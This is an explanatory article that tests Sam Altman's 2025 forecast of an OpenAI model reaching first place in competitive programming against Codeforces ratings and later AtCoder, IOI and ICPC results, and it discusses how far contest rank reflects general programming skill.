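OpenAI also says in its appendix that "the very best human competitors remain much stronger", with solve rates above 85%, while o3 solved about 72% of the problems. In the conclusion of the same paper, it describes its models as nearly matching the best humans in the world, which is hard to reconcile with that gap. The gap had closed by 2026, when a newer OpenAI system won a live contest against top human finalists, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*.

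## Altman's claims of 50th and first place, checked against later contests

Altman listed the rankings during a talk at the University of Tokyo on 3 February 2025. He said that OpenAI's first reasoning model was around the millionth-best competitive programmer in the world, a later one reached the top 10,000, and o3 was 175th. He added that an internal benchmark was "now around 50" and that "maybe we'll hit number one by the end of this year".

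The event included a question-and-answer session with 36 students, according to the University of Tokyo's *Dialogue at UTokyo GlobE #14* (2025). The rankings come from clips of the talk. Neither that account nor the university's other one, *UTokyo hosts OpenAI's Sam Altman for talk event with students* (2025), mentions them. Altman hedged both claims, saying "I think" before the 50 and "maybe" before the first place, but his remark had a deadline, so later results can test it.

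### What a "world rank" measures

OpenAI ranked o3 by finding where its estimated rating would fall among Codeforces' active users. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* places o3 among the top 200 active participants worldwide, which fits Altman's figure of 175th. The ranking covers only people who currently compete on Codeforces, so it leaves out retired champions and the many programmers who never enter contests.

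Most of Altman's sequence agrees with OpenAI's published percentiles, but the "millionth" does not. If 175th place is the 99.8th percentile, the leaderboard has about 175 / 0.002 = 87,500 people. o1, at the 89th percentile, would be about 9,600th, which matches "top 10,000". But o1-preview, the first reasoning model OpenAI released, was at the 62nd percentile, or about 33,000th. Even GPT-4o, at the 11th percentile, would be about 78,000th.

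OpenAI rounded the 99.8th percentile figure, so 175th place implies a field of between 70,000 and 117,000 people, far short of a million. Altman may have counted every registered account, been thinking of an earlier unreleased model, or spoken loosely. If both ranks are taken from the same list, the climb to 175th began at around 33,000th.

Altman didn't say what rating 50th place required, but a rough estimate is possible. o3's rating of 2727 gave it 175th place, and on a later Codeforces leaderboard the user in tenth place had 3376 and the leader had 3792. Moving from 175th to tenth means halving the rank a little over four times and gaining 649 points, or about 157 points per halving. If each halving takes about the same number of points, 50th place, which is 1.8 halvings from 175th, would take roughly 2727 + 1.8 × 157 ≈ 3010, just above the threshold for Legendary Grandmaster.

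On this estimate, the internal model was almost 300 points above o3 and almost 800 points below first place. The rating gap between 50th and first is therefore much larger than the gap between 175th and 50th. The Elo formula gives someone rated 3010 about a 1% chance of finishing above someone rated 3792. If the estimate is off by 100 points, which is realistic for estimates of this kind, the internal model could rank anywhere from about 30th to 80th.

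OpenAI's paper covers o3 and earlier systems but not this internal model, so the 50th-place figure has no published method. OpenAI also did not release a model at that level soon afterwards, since the o3 and o4-mini it released in April 2025 had estimated ratings close to the early o3's.

### What "number one" could mean

Altman's claim of first place most naturally refers to the Codeforces leaderboard, since the 175th-place figure came from there. Winning a contest against the best human competitors could also fairly count as being number one. A model could meet one standard without the other, because a rating summarises many contests and a win reflects only one.

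Headlines often generalize either result to all programmers. Romero (2025), for example, titled an article on a university contest *A Tandem of GPT-5 And [Mystery Model] Has Beaten the Best Human Coders*, but also wrote that at least a few dozen people were still ahead of the top models on Codeforces.

Altman also encouraged the broader reading, telling the students in the same talk that they would not be better programmers than AI, according to dev.ua's *Sam Altman told students that trying to beat AI is like trying*, which cites Business Insider. But he made that claim separately from the rankings and did not give it the same deadline.

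### Contests before the deadline

The main results since the talk are these:

| Contest | AI result | Best human result | Conditions for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2025 | OpenAI: second | first, by about 9.5% | live, ten hours, no human help |
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI: sixth | five students ahead | online track, 50 submissions per problem |
| ICPC World Finals, September 2025 | OpenAI: 12 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 | live, five hours, official judge |
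| AtCoder heuristic final, July 2026 | OpenAI: first | well behind | live, at an event OpenAI sponsored |
| AtCoder algorithm final, July 2026 | OpenAI: 8,300 points | 4,300 points | live exhibition match at the same event, no internet |
| IOI 2026 | NVIDIA: 535.4 points | 498.27 points | during the contest, unofficial and unsupervised, 50 submissions per problem |

AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, invites a small group of the world's best competitors to its World Tour Finals, which has two divisions. In the algorithm division, as on Codeforces, programs must compute exact answers efficiently. In the heuristic division, contestants spend hours improving their score on one open-ended task with no known perfect solution.

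OpenAI entered only the heuristic division in 2025 because its models were not yet good enough for the other division, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Its model led for most of the ten-hour contest. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, overtook it and won by 1.81 trillion points to 1.65 trillion, as Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) reports. The model finished ahead of the other 11 human finalists.

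Dębiak had worked at OpenAI, and heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) describes his opponent as a specially adapted model. The model did very well but didn't come first, and heuristic contests test something rather different from the Codeforces problems behind Altman's ranks.

At the IOI that summer, OpenAI's system placed sixth, behind five of the 330 students and well within the gold-medal range. It had the same five hours per contest day as the students. According to The Decoder, it chose which programs to submit using only a separate model and a basic heuristic.

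OpenAI's best claim to first place in 2025 comes from the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the leading contest for university teams. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, and no human team solved more than 11. The organisers' judge evaluated the system's programs alongside the students'. Ahmed El-Kishky of OpenAI confirmed to Willison (2025) that the models could run code but had no internet access.

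GPT-5, which was already publicly available, produced correct programs for 11 of the problems. An unreleased experimental model decided which programs to submit and solved the last problem itself. According to The Decoder (2025), that problem took nine submissions. Crouse (2025) reports in *How OpenAI Trained to Beat the World's Best Coders* that the experimental model solved it on its second attempt, so the other seven submissions may have come from GPT-5.

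Eight failed submissions would have added 160 minutes to a human team's penalty time, at 20 minutes each. ICPC uses penalties only to separate teams that have solved the same number of problems, so a team that solves 12 ranks above one that solves 11, regardless of penalties.

The comparison with the students is also unequal in other ways. Ficek and colleagues describe a format in which three students share one computer, so they have to take turns typing. OpenAI's models could write many programs for every problem at once, and Romero notes that OpenAI didn't say how many GPT-5 wrote. That advantage may not have decided the contest, because GPT-5 failed to solve the hardest problem and the experimental model used with it failed on its first attempt.

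Google DeepMind (2025) also entered a system, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which solved ten problems and would have placed second among the university teams. Systems from two companies had therefore reached the top of this contest by September 2025, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's result was a fluke.

### What happened in 2026

OpenAI entered and won both divisions of AtCoder's finals in July 2026, a very different result from the year before. Understanding AI reported that the organisers had chosen a heuristic problem they expected to suit people, but Dębiak said the AI had "completely demolished" the human competitors. He guessed that the humans would have needed at least a few more days to match its score.

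The algorithm final lasted seven hours and had 12 human finalists. OpenAI's system won and was the only entrant to solve all five problems; no person solved problem C or problem E. Two hours in, the system had tried problems D and E several times without success, and it took about three hours to solve D. Dębiak saw this as a sign of improvement, because earlier systems had tended either to find a solution quickly or to make no progress.

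OpenAI sponsored the event, so outsiders have reason to ask about the conditions. The Decoder reports that the system had no internet access and combined one model, comparable to GPT-5.6, with a small program for using more test-time compute, but does not report how much compute it used. The human finalists had a reason to try, since anyone who won the final and beat the AI would receive 600,000 yen. More computing power may have widened the margin, but sponsorship doesn't explain why 12 of the world's best competitors all failed on two problems.

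During the livestream, Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that the team could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier. Six months earlier was January 2026, just after Altman's deadline, so the remark is the best available evidence of what OpenAI could do at the end of 2025.

This doesn't quite prove that the January system would have lost. Problems D and E were harder than any AtCoder problem the team had seen, and the human finalists couldn't easily solve most of the set either, so an AI that solved two problems might have placed well. In tests on earlier AtCoder contests, the July system usually solved everything in under an hour, but Minaiev didn't say how the January system had done on them.

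In August, NVIDIA's specialised system outscored every student at IOI 2026. Xu Qiwen of China had the highest score among the nearly 400 students, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026). NVIDIA ran the system on the contestants' submission platform, without internet access, before the problems became public. The IOI did not supervise the run or include it in the rankings.

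For each problem, the system submitted five rounds of ten programs, using the scores from each round to write better programs in the next. It could generate up to 1,800 programs per problem, with as many as 760 GPUs running at once. Ficek and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison did not use equal resources.

NVIDIA also ran its more general procedure five times after the contest. The scores averaged 521.72 points and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. NVIDIA's win therefore didn't depend on the special preparation, although the worst run would have lost narrowly to Xu, the best student, who scored 498.27.

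This was NVIDIA's result, so it can't count as OpenAI reaching number one. The Decoder had expected OpenAI to make IOI 2026 its next target. But Ficek and colleagues, writing after the contest, describe their system as, to their knowledge, the first to outscore the top human on an IOI problem set. That suggests OpenAI had not announced a higher score by then.

ICPC has no 2026 result yet. The organisers had planned the World Finals for 15–20 November in Dubai, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC*, but ICPC now lists them for 4–9 April 2027.

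### Did OpenAI reach first place?

If Altman's forecast of first place referred to the Codeforces rankings, it was probably wrong. OpenAI never published an estimate that put a model first by the end of 2025, and according to Romero, a few dozen people were still ahead that September. A model could have passed all of them in the last three months, but Minaiev's remark makes this unlikely. The leaders were rated hundreds of points above 50th place, and a model with a rating like theirs should have been able to do better on hard AtCoder problems.

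By late 2026, an OpenAI model would probably come first on a Codeforces-style rating. In the contest it won, OpenAI's system scored almost twice as many points as the runner-up and solved two problems that nobody else did. This is stronger evidence than the win alone, because an entrant exactly as good as each of its 12 opponents would win one contest in 13, or about 8% of the time, but would be very unlikely to win in that way. A rating also requires a series of contests under fixed conditions, which is missing here.

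If "number one" means winning an elite contest, OpenAI met Altman's deadline at the ICPC, with more than three months to spare, but missed it at the IOI and AtCoder. The ICPC is a weaker test of Altman's claim because it ranks student teams, while he was ranking individual competitors. AtCoder's algorithm final is a better test because it brings together top individuals of any age. OpenAI won it about seven months after the deadline.

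Altman was therefore slightly too optimistic about the date. In February 2025, OpenAI's best published result in a live contest was still the 49th percentile at IOI 2024. Even so, believing his forecast would have been closer to the truth than dismissing it as hype.

### From contest rank to programming in general

Altman's other remarks in Tokyo suggest that by "number one" he didn't mean the best programmer in general. He said there was "a lot of research still to get to" a coding agent, a system that can carry out larger programming tasks by itself, and that reinforcement learning improved models in some areas but not all. He evidently thought a model might top the contest rankings before it could do much of a software engineer's job.

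OpenAI's own tests from that period show how much the two can differ. Besides contest problems, it tested its models on HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 project tasks involving several files and web frameworks such as React.js and Django. o1 completed 63.92% of them on the first attempt. The improvements OpenAI reports imply that o1-preview completed about 61% and GPT-4o about 51%.

GPT-4o was near the bottom of the Codeforces ratings but completed half of these projects. o1 was ahead of 89% of Codeforces competitors but completed only 13 percentage points more of the projects than GPT-4o. The two gains aren't directly comparable because percentiles and completion rates are different scales. Still, anyone who judged GPT-4o by its contest rank would have badly underestimated its usefulness for ordinary work.

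The gains were larger on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that people had checked for fairness. Each model had five tries to produce a working patch. o1-preview scored 8.1 points higher than GPT-4o, o1 gained another 8.6, and an early version of o3 gained another 22.8. Based on these results, OpenAI argues that better reasoning helps with real-world tasks as well as contests.

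That seems right, since the models rank in the same order on SWE-bench as on Codeforces. But the models differed in more than reasoning. For example, OpenAI had not trained o1-preview to run code or edit files, so it used a separate framework for that model. More importantly, OpenAI reports no human scores on either set, so the results show that o3 was better than o1 at fixing software but not how it ranked among human programmers.

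Contest problems are unusually convenient for this kind of comparison because the statement contains everything the entrant needs, an automatic judge decides whether the program works, and the contest ends within hours. Much of a programmer's job has none of these features. Programmers have to work out what users want and change large programs without breaking them, and they may not discover their mistakes until months later.

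OpenAI's researchers did not treat contest wins as proof of general programming ability. El-Kishky told interviewers after the ICPC that competitions were "not really an end goal in themselves" but a way to measure progress. According to Crouse, OpenAI's longer-term aim was to build agents that could work independently for days, weeks or months. After reporting the 2026 AtCoder wins, Understanding AI concluded that human programmers weren't obsolete, "at least not yet".

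No agreed ranking of programmers in general exists, so the forecast can't be scored if it is read as a claim about all programmers. The 2026 wins also don't measure how well the same models would handle a month-long software project. Tests on projects of that length would be much better evidence of that.
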